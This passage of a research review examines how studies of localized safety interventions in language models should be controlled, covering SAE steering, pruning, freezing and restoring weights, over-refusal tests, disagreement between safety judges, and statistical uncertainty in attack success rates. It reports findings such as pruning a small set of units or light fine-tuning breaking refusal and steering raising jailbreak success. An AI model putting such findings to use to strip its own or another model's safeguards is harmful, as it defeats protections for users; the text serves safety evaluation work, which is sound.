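The last test is the closest to steering, and full training gave no advantage on it. A successful edit with an SAE feature is therefore not enough to show that the SAE recovered a direction the model uses.

Soft-frozen features are only partly random, however. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component in any perpendicular direction. A soft-frozen feature can therefore reach a cosine of at least 0.6 with almost any concept, while a random direction in Gemma-2-2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The good scores of soft-frozen SAEs show that badly aligned features can do well on the tests, but not that random directions steer as well as learned ones.

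Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs behave similarly on real activations, features for rare safety-relevant concepts are among the most likely to be missing.

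A steering study could use a partly random SAE as a control for its whole procedure. The researchers would search it for refusal features, tune the strength, and steer with whatever they found, just as they did with the trained SAE. Because the control includes the search, it would play the same role as shuffled labels do for neurons.

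## Controls for pruning, freezing and restoring weights

Developers often train a finished model further, for instance on medical conversations, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and both can accidentally weaken its safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier findings that even completely harmless training data can weaken safety, and that examples with lists or mathematical formats do the most damage. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-Chat on GSM8K math problems, its harmful score rose from 0 to 41.

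Pruning deletes units, either to compress the model or to learn which units its safety depends on. Freezing is meant to prevent a loss of safety by keeping chosen units at their current values while later training changes the rest. Restoring is meant to undo such a loss by returning damaged units to their old values or retraining them on safety examples. All three can affect safety even if the researchers chose the wrong units.

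### Pruning

Magnitude pruning, the usual way to compress a model, deletes the weights closest to zero. A method meant to preserve safety has to beat both magnitude pruning and random pruning at equal sparsity (the same share of weights removed), because almost any method looks safe if it removes very little. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares an alignment-aware method with ordinary pruning in this way. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 21.6% of the time with the alignment-aware method and 35.3% of the time with ordinary pruning.

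Magnitude pruning is a much weaker control when the aim is to find out where safety is located. It removes the weights that probably matter least, so a targeted set will nearly always do more damage. Ordinary random pruning has a similar weakness. A popular score for choosing weights, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient:

score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

The targeted set tends to contain large weights, and deleting a large weight changes the model more than deleting an average one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore uses a random control that has the same number of weights as the targeted set in every component, with similar magnitudes. Where the targeted set already included most of the large weights, the researchers drew control weights from neighboring size ranges.

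Li and Kim pruned two groups of units that can serve as controls, though they didn't prune random units. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the 1.4% of units critical only to safety raised ASR from 15.5% to 86.5%. Removing 6.6% of units, all classed as redundant, lowered ASR to 12.5%. This control is easy to beat because redundant units scored lowest for safety and general ability combined. Removing the 6.8% of units most critical to general ability is a harder test because those units are influential too. It cut average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 61.2% to 44.4% but raised ASR only to 20%, so influence alone can't explain the effect of the safety units.

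The Llama-3 figures are also more reliable than the Llama-2 figures. For Llama-2, Li and Kim report an average ASR of 66% after pruning the safety units, but the two conditions they list, 19% with a system prompt and 84% without one, average 51.5%.

Random controls can be so easy to beat that they fail to separate good searches from mediocre ones. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to selected weights instead of deleting them. Its own score, ESI, multiplies the typical spread of a weight by the gradient of a safety rating. Without noise, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 15.3% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

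| Weights chosen by | 0.1% of weights | 1% of weights | 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| SN-Tune's search | 24.5% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| SNIP | 28.2% | 37.6% | 47.8% |
| ESI | 42.4% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

Disturbing a random 5% of the weights did less harm than disturbing the 0.1% chosen by any of the three searches. However, disturbing the weights ESI chose raised the attack success rate (ASR) several times as much as disturbing those chosen by SN-Tune's search. A study with only a random control could have presented any of the three sets of weights as "the" safety weights.

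A repair that restores pruned weights also needs a random control, because restoring any weight makes the model less compressed. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restored safety in vision-language models after half of their weights were pruned, lowering the attack success rate by less than four points in every category of harm. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen pruned weights would show how much of such a small gain depends on which weights are restored.

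### Why freezing anything can look protective

Freezing uses the mask from SN-Tune the other way round, blocking updates to the selected weights and allowing all the others.

Let tᵢ be the gradient of the new task's loss for weight i, and sᵢ the gradient of the safety loss. For a small step of size η in plain gradient descent, with both sums taken over the unfrozen weights,

change in task loss ≈ −η Σ tᵢ²
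change in safety loss ≈ −η Σ tᵢsᵢ

Training damages safety when the second sum is negative. Freezing a random 30% of the weights shrinks both sums by about 30% on average, so the model loses less safety but also learns less. If training then continues until the model has learned as much as it would have without freezing, it should also lose roughly as much safety. Targeted freezing helps only if the frozen weights account for a larger share of the damage than of the learning.

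The right control is therefore to freeze an equal number of randomly chosen units and compare the two models after they have improved equally on the new task. Equal improvement matters because freezing safety parameters limits how well a model can adapt, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) points out.

In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues used pruning and low-rank changes to find sparse regions that safety depended on. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) recounts that removing these regions weakened safety, but freezing them during later training did not preserve it. According to Li and Kim, training on as few as 50 examples from the general chat dataset Alpaca was enough to break safety.

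Freezing a unit may not preserve safety, even if removing that unit breaks it. One reason is that frozen weights can still receive different inputs. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) explains that freezing weights in a transformer leaves the residual stream connected, so changes in trainable layers reach the frozen ones. A neuron that used to respond to harmful requests may therefore stop doing so even though its own weights haven't changed.

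### Freezing units found by pruning

Li and Kim had more success. They froze the safety-critical units of Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with some or all of the "complex" units, which serve both safety and general ability, and then trained the model on ordinary data. For comparison, they also tried freezing the neurons found by SN-Tune's search, with the set enlarged to 6.3% of the model, and a block of nine layers that earlier work had identified as safety layers. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Before the training on ordinary data, it was 2.4%.

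| Frozen part | Share frozen | After Alpaca | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Safety units and top complex units | 7.3% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Neurons from SN-Tune's search | 6.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Safety units and more complex units | 28.1% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| Safety layers | 28.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Safety units and all complex units | 72% | 7.9% | 9.7% |

Li and Kim doubled the number of epochs for their method so that its final training loss was no higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. This largely rules out the explanation that their frozen models were safer because they had learned less. Scores on ten general benchmarks were also about the same with and without freezing.

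Freezing 7.3% of the model prevented about 40% of the added harm, and freezing ten times as much prevented only 53% to 66%. Most of the benefit came from the first 7.3%, which suggests that the ranking puts useful units near the top. The largest setting is hardly sparse, because it leaves only 28% of the units free to change.

The comparison with SN-Tune's neurons is harder to interpret. Freezing Li and Kim's units during Alpaca training led to only one fewer unsafe answer on HEx-PHI than freezing SN-Tune's neurons, though the difference was larger on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests (1.7% unsafe answers compared with 3.5%). The results may be close because both searches find units that matter, or because freezing any 6% or 7% of the model works about as well. Li and Kim don't report freezing random units, which would test the second explanation.

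They used LoRA and two other lightweight methods to test whether updating less of the model is enough to preserve safety. After training on Alpaca, 25.2% of the LoRA-tuned model's answers received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning and 4.5% for their method. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from identifying the right components "rather than simply freezing the model".

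LoRA isn't a substitute for random freezing, however, because its update can also change entries in safety units. The LoRA figure for Alpaca comes from an earlier study, and the 4.5% comes from the setting that freezes 72% of the units. The comparison shows that training few parameters doesn't guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a random 7.3% of the units stay fixed.

### Freezing directions instead of weights

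Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that freezing individual weights works poorly because safety is spread over many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects the inputs H that reach a layer during safety examples, and finds the main directions in which those inputs vary:

H Hᵀ = U Σ Uᵀ
W̃ = W U

The columns of U are the directions, in order of importance, and W̃ is the same weight matrix expressed in terms of them. WSR-Tune then freezes the entries of W̃ with the largest gradients on safety data and trains the rest.

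The researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task and averaged its harmful score over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen. Freezing the 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights most relevant to safety lowered it to 34.0, 21.4 and 18.4, respectively. Freezing 10% after the change of coordinates lowered it to 14.7.

These scores need to be read alongside performance on the new task. Activations may vary a lot in the same directions on other text as on safety prompts, so freezing those directions could restrict learning more than freezing the same number of ordinary weights would. Kim and colleagues report a better overall trade-off between safety and task performance. Two random controls would show where the advantage comes from. Freezing a random 10% of W̃ would test the choice of entries, while replacing U with a random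 rotation and repeating the selection would test the choice of directions.

There seem to be no published safety results from 2025 or 2026 for random freezing at equal task performance. It is therefore still unclear whether localized freezing beats random freezing, although Li and Kim's results make an advantage plausible.

### RSN-Tune

Zhao and colleagues tried to make safety more durable before later training. Their method, RSN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons that are not also "foundation neurons", which the same search finds on Wikipedia text. They expected later training to change mostly foundation neurons and leave the others alone. Li and Kim, and separately Kim and colleagues, describe the method as freezing safety neurons, but Zhao and colleagues strengthened the neurons first and then ran the later training as usual.

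| Model | Measure | Before GSM8K training | After, no preparation | After, SN-Tune first | After, RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | harmful score | 0.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| | GSM8K | 16.8 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | harmful score | 36.0 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 41.0 |
| | GSM8K | 43.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 63.2 |

With RSN-Tune, both models gained almost as much on GSM8K as they did without preparation, so it passes the test of equal learning. The reduction in harm is more convincing for Mistral than for Llama. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests they are based on 100 prompts. If so, the 31-point gap between SN-Tune and RSN-Tune for Mistral is nearly five standard errors, while the 12-point gap for Llama is less than two.

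The table has no row for a random subset of the safety neurons equal in number to those RSN-Tune trains, though. RSN-Tune leaves out every safety neuron that is also a foundation neuron, so it trains fewer neurons than SN-Tune. If Llama's harmful score after GSM8K training had again been about 26 with the random subset, avoiding foundation neurons would not be the explanation. Zhao and colleagues could also have tested their reasoning directly by measuring how far each group of neurons moved during the GSM8K training.

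A developer would want a different baseline, mixing the 50 refusal documents into the GSM8K data. This requires no search, and it continues to train the model to refuse while it learns mathematics.

### Mixing in safety examples compared with restoring neurons

*NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, compares a localized method with mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on uploaded examples, some of which may be harmful. The method repairs the model after fine-tuning, without more training. It selects important entries (which the paper calls neurons) in the model's LoRA matrices, finds the layers where these entries changed most, and replaces the entries in those layers with values from a safer reference model.

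The reference is safer than the company's original model. Yi and colleagues start with an ordinary fine-tuned version W₀ and a version Wₐ with additional safety training, and continue in the same direction:

W_ref = Wₐ + β (Wₐ − W₀)

with β = 0.9. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, 5% of which they had replaced with harmful ones.

| Protection | Harmful answers |
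|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| Safety examples mixed into training (VLGuard) | 53.2% |
| Random entries restored | 46.1% |
| Entries chosen by SNIP restored | 30.1% |
| NLSR | 20.4% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task was between 94.8% and 96.2% in every case, so the methods can be compared directly on safety. NLSR beat mixing by 33 points, and its selection clearly beat random restoration.

Restoring random entries still provided 29% of NLSR's improvement. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety-related neurons that the random set happened to include. That explanation fits reasonably well, because they selected 20% of the entries, and a random 20% would contain about a fifth of the important ones. The remaining 9 percentage points or so could be chance, or a small benefit from copying any entries from a safer model.

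Much of NLSR's lead over mixing comes from the amplified reference, not from the choice of neurons. In a separate test on news classification, NLSR's share of harmful answers was 44.4% without amplification and 29.9% with it, compared with 50.7% for mixing. On GSM8K, the figures were 41.5%, 25.1% and 51.0%. Amplification accounts for about two-thirds of the lead in both cases. A fairer test of localization would add the same safety direction to the whole fine-tuned model. Kim and colleagues mention one such method, RESTA, but it isn't among NLSR's baselines.

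NLSR's advantage over mixing also depended on how the original model had learned safety. NLSR beat mixing by 18 to 35 points after four kinds of preference training, but mixing did slightly better after plain supervised training (44.8% harmful answers, compared with 46.6% for NLSR).

Mixing may have been a weak baseline. *DataRx* (2026) found that randomly adding safety data to later training gives very inconsistent results, and suggests that the choice of safety examples matters more than whether developers add any. Mixing also gave inconsistent results in Yi and colleagues' experiments, where it raised the share of harmful answers from 34.2% to 41.0% when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. Localized restoration has beaten one version of mixing under most of the conditions tested, but a well-chosen mixture could be considerably stronger.

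### Retraining a damaged model

The natural baseline for a method that repairs a model with new training is ordinary safety training of the same model on the same examples. Behrouzi and colleagues tested NeST on ten models that other developers had adapted for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Average ASR was 44.5% in the original models and 53.8% in the adapted ones. After NeST retrained the neuron groups it had found in the originals, ASR fell to 0.8% on average and at most 1.6%.

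The results table compares each adapted model only with its original and with itself before repair, and has no row for full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning with the same kind of data reached 1.0% on the original models, so it would probably have repaired the adapted ones about as well. The 53-point fall therefore shows that NeST's training works on adapted models, but most of the fall may be due to the safety examples.

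A repair also has to preserve what the later training taught. Behrouzi and colleagues tested general abilities after applying NeST to the original models, and average MMLU accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2%. They don't report how well the repaired models answer medical questions or write Korean. The harmless half of NeST's usual training data consists of reasoning questions, which may do little to protect those skills. Full fine-tuning might damage the skills more, which would be a strong argument for NeST, but testing this requires comparing the methods on each model's own task.

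The study's more specific claim is that neurons found in an original model remain useful in its descendants. Testing this would require two more runs per model, one with neurons from a fresh search and one with matched random neurons. If the random neurons worked as well, storing the original neurons and groups would be unnecessary.

Random neurons don't always come so close. *SafeEvo* (2026) trained a "refusal circuit" that it had located in each of three models, and compared this with training an equal number of randomly selected parameters in the same way. ASR on HarmBench, with its spread, was:

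| Model | Refusal circuit trained | Random parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 ± 3.3% | 20.3 ± 6.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.3 ± 5.5% | 19.8 ± 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.4 ± 2.4% | 12.6 ± 7.0% |

These gaps of 7 to 15 points are much larger than the gaps of under two points that Shi and colleagues found on a vision-language model. The confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models, but they cover variation between prompts, not between random sets. The random parameters may also have needed a higher learning rate, as random masks did in Xu and Zhang's work. Still, *SafeEvo* is the better guide to what a repair study should include, because it shows how much of the improvement remains when the location is random.

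## Comparing at equal usefulness and with more than one judge

Most of the comparisons so far rank methods by attack success rate (ASR). A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" would get the best possible score, an ASR of zero, even though it is useless.

SN-Tune had a similar result when Zhao and colleagues ran it for ten epochs, which reduced both the harmful score and the ability score to zero. They judge harmfulness by searching the output for keywords, so a harmful score of zero could mean that the model refused or that it produced gibberish.

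A model that refuses a random share q of all requests, harmful or not, makes a more demanding baseline. If A₀ and U₀ are the ASR and usefulness of the untouched model, this one has

ASR = (1 − q) A₀
usefulness = (1 − q) U₀

A method that does no better than refusing a random fraction q of all requests doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. NeST does much better. To match its reduction in ASR from 44.5% to 1.1%, random refusal would need q = 97.5%, which would cut the average MMLU score from 60.9% to about 1.5%. With NeST, the score was 57.2%.

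### Equal losses and whole curves

Random refusal is easy to beat, so the harder comparison is between two methods that both work. Suppose the untouched model has an ASR of 40% and gives useful answers to 90% of harmless requests. Methods A and B each have a strength setting, and stronger settings make the model both safer and less useful. These figures are invented:

| Useful answers | ASR, method A | ASR, method B |
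|---|---|---|
| 88% | 20% | 12% |
| 84% | 9% | 9% |
| 78% | 3% | 7% |

If A's developers publish its strongest setting and B's developers publish its gentlest, A seems to win, 3% to 12%. When both methods lose two points of usefulness, B wins, 12% to 20%.

Fixing the acceptable loss of usefulness in advance gives a clear answer, but only for that loss. A developer who could accept losing 12 points should choose method A. Plotting attack success rate against usefulness at every setting shows where the curves cross and lets readers apply their own limit. The studies of unlearning in planted locations used both approaches to compare forgetting and retention.

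Researchers can also hold safety constant and compare how much usefulness each method loses. In the study by Luo and colleagues, dense steering beat SAE features on this comparison when adding refusal to Gemma-2-9B, although the SAE features had looked better at equal perturbation.

Trade-off plots are most informative when they include ordinary training. *Steer2Edit* (2026) plots full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, both trained on a small set of safety examples. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the model often refused harmless requests too, while LoRA barely changed the model. The low rank probably doesn't fully explain LoRA's weak effect, since rank-1 LoRA trained on 20,000 examples lowered ASR from 44.5% to 7.6% in the NeST study.

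### The evidence on NeST's side effects

Behrouzi and colleagues tested over-refusal on 500 harmless prompts. The ten NeST models refused 0.9% of them on average, and none refused more than 1.6%. But the prompts came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless half of NeST's training data, so NeST had been trained to answer questions like these. A model that refused everything except reasoning questions would have passed this test. It would also have had a very low attack success rate, because jailbreaks don't look like reasoning questions.

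The capability benchmarks make such an extreme rule unlikely. Average accuracy fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K, 4.9 on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and 3.7 on MMLU. Behrouzi and colleagues take these small losses as evidence against over-refusal, because the benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for exam questions, but these are unlikely to be mistaken for requests for help with a crime, so the scores don't show whether the model refuses harmless prompts that resemble such requests.

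The larger gap is that the paper reports over-refusal and capability only for NeST, and over-refusal only after training. Full fine-tuning and LoRA may have lost more or less usefulness than NeST, so readers can't compare the three methods at an equal loss. LoRA may have a higher ASR because it lost less usefulness. Behrouzi and colleagues varied NeST's threshold for selecting neurons and got average ASRs of 0.5%, 1.1% and 3.7%, which gives the safety half of a trade-off curve. Measuring MMLU and over-refusal at each threshold, and at several LoRA checkpoints, would complete the comparison.

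### Borderline prompts

Over-refusal is most likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 such prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. It pairs safe prompts containing phrases like "kill a process" with unsafe counterparts, so that a model can't do well by reacting to keywords (*CourtGuard*, 2026). The unsafe prompts are also needed because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the safe ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and only 76.0% of the unsafe ones. The NeST study used different models, but a rate near 10% leaves much more room for methods to differ than a rate near 1%.

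One borderline test may not be enough to measure over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated its own borderline prompts and found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more of these prompts (rank correlation 0.836). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the borderline prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas had found almost no such relation across 21 models. The studies' different prompts could explain the disagreement, since over-refusal on the *SSP-Bench* prompts correlated weakly and negatively with over-refusal on XSTest. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that XSTest and similar benchmarks test each prompt separately, so they miss models that answer a request but refuse a paraphrase of it.

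The opposite problem arises when a test of harmful requests contains harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a jailbreak study had listed as forbidden political activity. Answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. On prompts like these, over-refusal lowers ASR and so is scored as safety.

### Safety under pressure

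A method can also pass ordinary tests of both safety and usefulness and still make the model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested five methods of steering four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general ability and their refusals of plain harmful requests. But jailbreaks succeeded more often in all four models, even when the examples used to compute the steering vectors included refusals of harmful requests. The methods that improved usefulness most also tended to weaken resistance to jailbreaks most.

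Steering can affect safety even when it doesn't target refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered models toward traits such as openness and self-awareness. The attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but often by much more under simple jailbreaks. Some vectors made the models safer and others less safe, depending largely on whether they pointed with or against the refusal direction.

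These side effects may be avoidable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed a learned component from such vectors, which brought ASR back to roughly the unsteered model's level or below while keeping most of the intended effect. They measured over-refusal on 100 ordinary prompts and the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, a combination missing from the NeST study.

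### When the judge changes the result

Behrouzi and colleagues scored their main test with two judges, both language models trained to recognize unsafe text. These are the average ASRs for the ten models:

| Method | Qwen3Guard | Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| SN-Tune | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| Circuit breakers, original data | 27.1% | 14.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
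| NeST | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 3.2% |

SN-Tune ranks below the untouched model according to Qwen3Guard, but above both the untouched model and circuit breakers according to Llama-Guard. NeST's lead over LoRA shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.5. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that the methods' order is stable, which is true of the bottom three rows but not of SN-Tune.

Llama-Guard gives the untouched models a lower ASR than Qwen3Guard does, but it gives the NeST and fully fine-tuned models a higher one, so it is not simply more lenient. On Llama-3.2-1B, full fine-tuning cut ASR from 40.5% to 2.1% according to Qwen3Guard, but only from 15.1% to 14.8% according to Llama-Guard. The scoring rule may partly explain this disagreement. With Qwen3Guard, an answer counted as a successful attack only if it contained no explicit refusal, so a model that began with a refusal and then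 helped anyway would have been scored as safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain how a judge can favor one system over another. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of these that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens when the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough, and the judge needs to have the same TPR and the same FPR on both systems.

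For very safe models, the formula reduces to roughly E(ASR) = FPR. If 0.5% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones, the measured ASR will be about 3.5%, and most of that will be error. The Llama-Guard figures of 3.2%, 3.9% and 4.4% may therefore differ mainly because the judge wrongly flags safe answers more often for some methods than for others.

Human labels suggest that judges can be unreliable on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 labels for answers to attacks on four models and found that four safety judges, including Llama-Guard, were only slightly better than chance on average. The labelers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the study leaves out the clear refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. A fall in ASR from 44.5% to 1.1% may therefore still be real, but a difference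 of half a point could easily come from judge error.

Using several judges helps reveal such problems, but it can't settle which judge is right. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' labels for the same answers, so it reports its results under more than one judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of request but still disagreed with the human labels, so agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right.

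Over-refusal needs a judge other than a safety classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier labels the refusal of a harmless request safe, because the refusal contains nothing harmful. In that study, Llama-Guard usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than a search for refusal phrases did.

### Incoherent text and human audits

The largest disagreement between judges is on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model in Luo and colleagues' study. They ablated 1,600 SAE features to remove refusal, then scored the model's answers with Llama-Guard and with a HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request. The attack success rate was 0.477 with Llama-Guard and 0.008 with the HarmBench classifier. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.01.

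The two judges' scores were much closer for dense steering of the same model, at 0.423 and 0.363. The judges also agreed fairly well on SAE ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, which used prompts from the same source, so the prompts can't explain the disagreement. With the SAE intervention, the small model seems to have produced text that sounded unsafe but didn't do what the user had asked.

Luo and colleagues had already filtered out incoherent answers with an automatic check of length, word variety, share of letters and repeated phrases. The filter matters at high strengths, since ablating 3,200 features in Gemma-2-9B left only 31% of answers coherent. But the small model's score of 0.477 was calculated after filtering, so the answers the second judge rejected had passed the filter.

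To test the filter, one person read 101 answers from Gemma-2-9B. The automatic checks had marked 30 of the sampled answers from 3,200-feature ablation as unsafe but incoherent, and the reader found that all 30 were degenerate text. The checks had marked another 30, from 1,600-feature ablation, as unsafe and coherent, and the reader found that 25 of them were harmful. These samples are small, so even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. A stronger audit would use at least two readers who don't know which method produced each answer.

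Methods that add refusal need a different rule for incoherent text than attacks that remove it. Luo and colleagues were trying to break refusal, so discarding gibberish removed false successes. For SN-Tune or NeST, the same filter would count gibberish as safe, so a method could score better by damaging the model. Li, Fastowski and colleagues avoid this by giving their judge a third label for incomprehensible answers, so researchers can report their share separately. This could also matter for circuit breakers, which train a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that such text may make judges even less accurate, which might explain some of the high ASRs for circuit breakers in the NeST study.

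An audit that covers both flagged and unflagged answers can also correct the ASR. With TPR and FPR estimated separately for each method, solving the earlier formula for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Auditing only the flagged answers shows how many are false alarms, but not how many harmful answers the judge missed.

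### Uncertainty over prompts, models and seeds

Even with a perfect judge, a small difference in ASR may be due to the choice of prompts. Researchers usually test two methods on the same prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt gives a more precise answer than treating the two ASRs as unrelated. If the first method alone fails on b of m prompts and the second alone fails on c, then

difference = (b − c) / m
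standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

Suppose one method fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, another fails on 30, and both fail on 25 of the same prompts. Then only the first method fails on 25 prompts (b = 25), and only the second fails on 5 (c = 5). The failure rates differ by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.1. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to 0.3 to 3.7.

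Luo and colleagues get their intervals from a paired bootstrap. They redraw the 960 test items at random, with repeats, recalculate the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. The 960 items come from six random splits of the prompts, 160 in each, and the items in each split share one refusal direction and one ranking of features. Redrawing single items treats them as independent, so the intervals may be too narrow. Redrawing whole splits would account for this, but six is a small number to draw from.

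The NeST paper gives no confidence intervals for its attack success rates (ASRs), but it reports results for each of the ten models, which allows a paired comparison. The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, the standard multiplier for ten pairs.

| Difference in ASR | Judge | Average, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA minus NeST | Qwen3Guard | 6.5 | 1.7 to 11.3 |
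| LoRA minus NeST | Llama-Guard | 0.5 | −2.6 to 3.6 |
| SN-Tune minus untouched | Qwen3Guard | 5.9 | −5.9 to 17.7 |
| SN-Tune minus untouched | Llama-Guard | −5.8 | −13.5 to 2.0 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. NeST beat LoRA on all ten models by Qwen3Guard's scores but on only six by Llama-Guard's, and without Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA would have had the lower average by Llama-Guard's scores. SN-Tune's effect ranged from a fall of 31 points on Llama-3.2-3B to a rise of 31 on Phi-4, so neither judge's scores are good evidence that it makes models safer or less safe on average. Several of the ten models are close relatives, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the intervals indicate.

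Testing one answer per prompt leaves out another source of variation. Behrouzi and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, but deployed models usually sample, and users can try again. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed for 39% of prompts. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. With a 2% false positive rate and independent errors, it would flag at least one response for 64% of prompts after 50 attempts, even if every response were safe. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if both methods faced the same number of attempts.

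Training and neuron selection also vary with the random seed. When Behrouzi and colleagues changed the seed of NeST's probe, the selected sets shared 76.8% of their combined neurons on average, and only 63.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. They don't report how much this changed ASR. More test prompts can't reveal that, just as they can't make up for having only one random set of neurons. Running NeST and LoRA with five seeds each and calculating the interval from the spread between runs would show whether a half-point lead is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.
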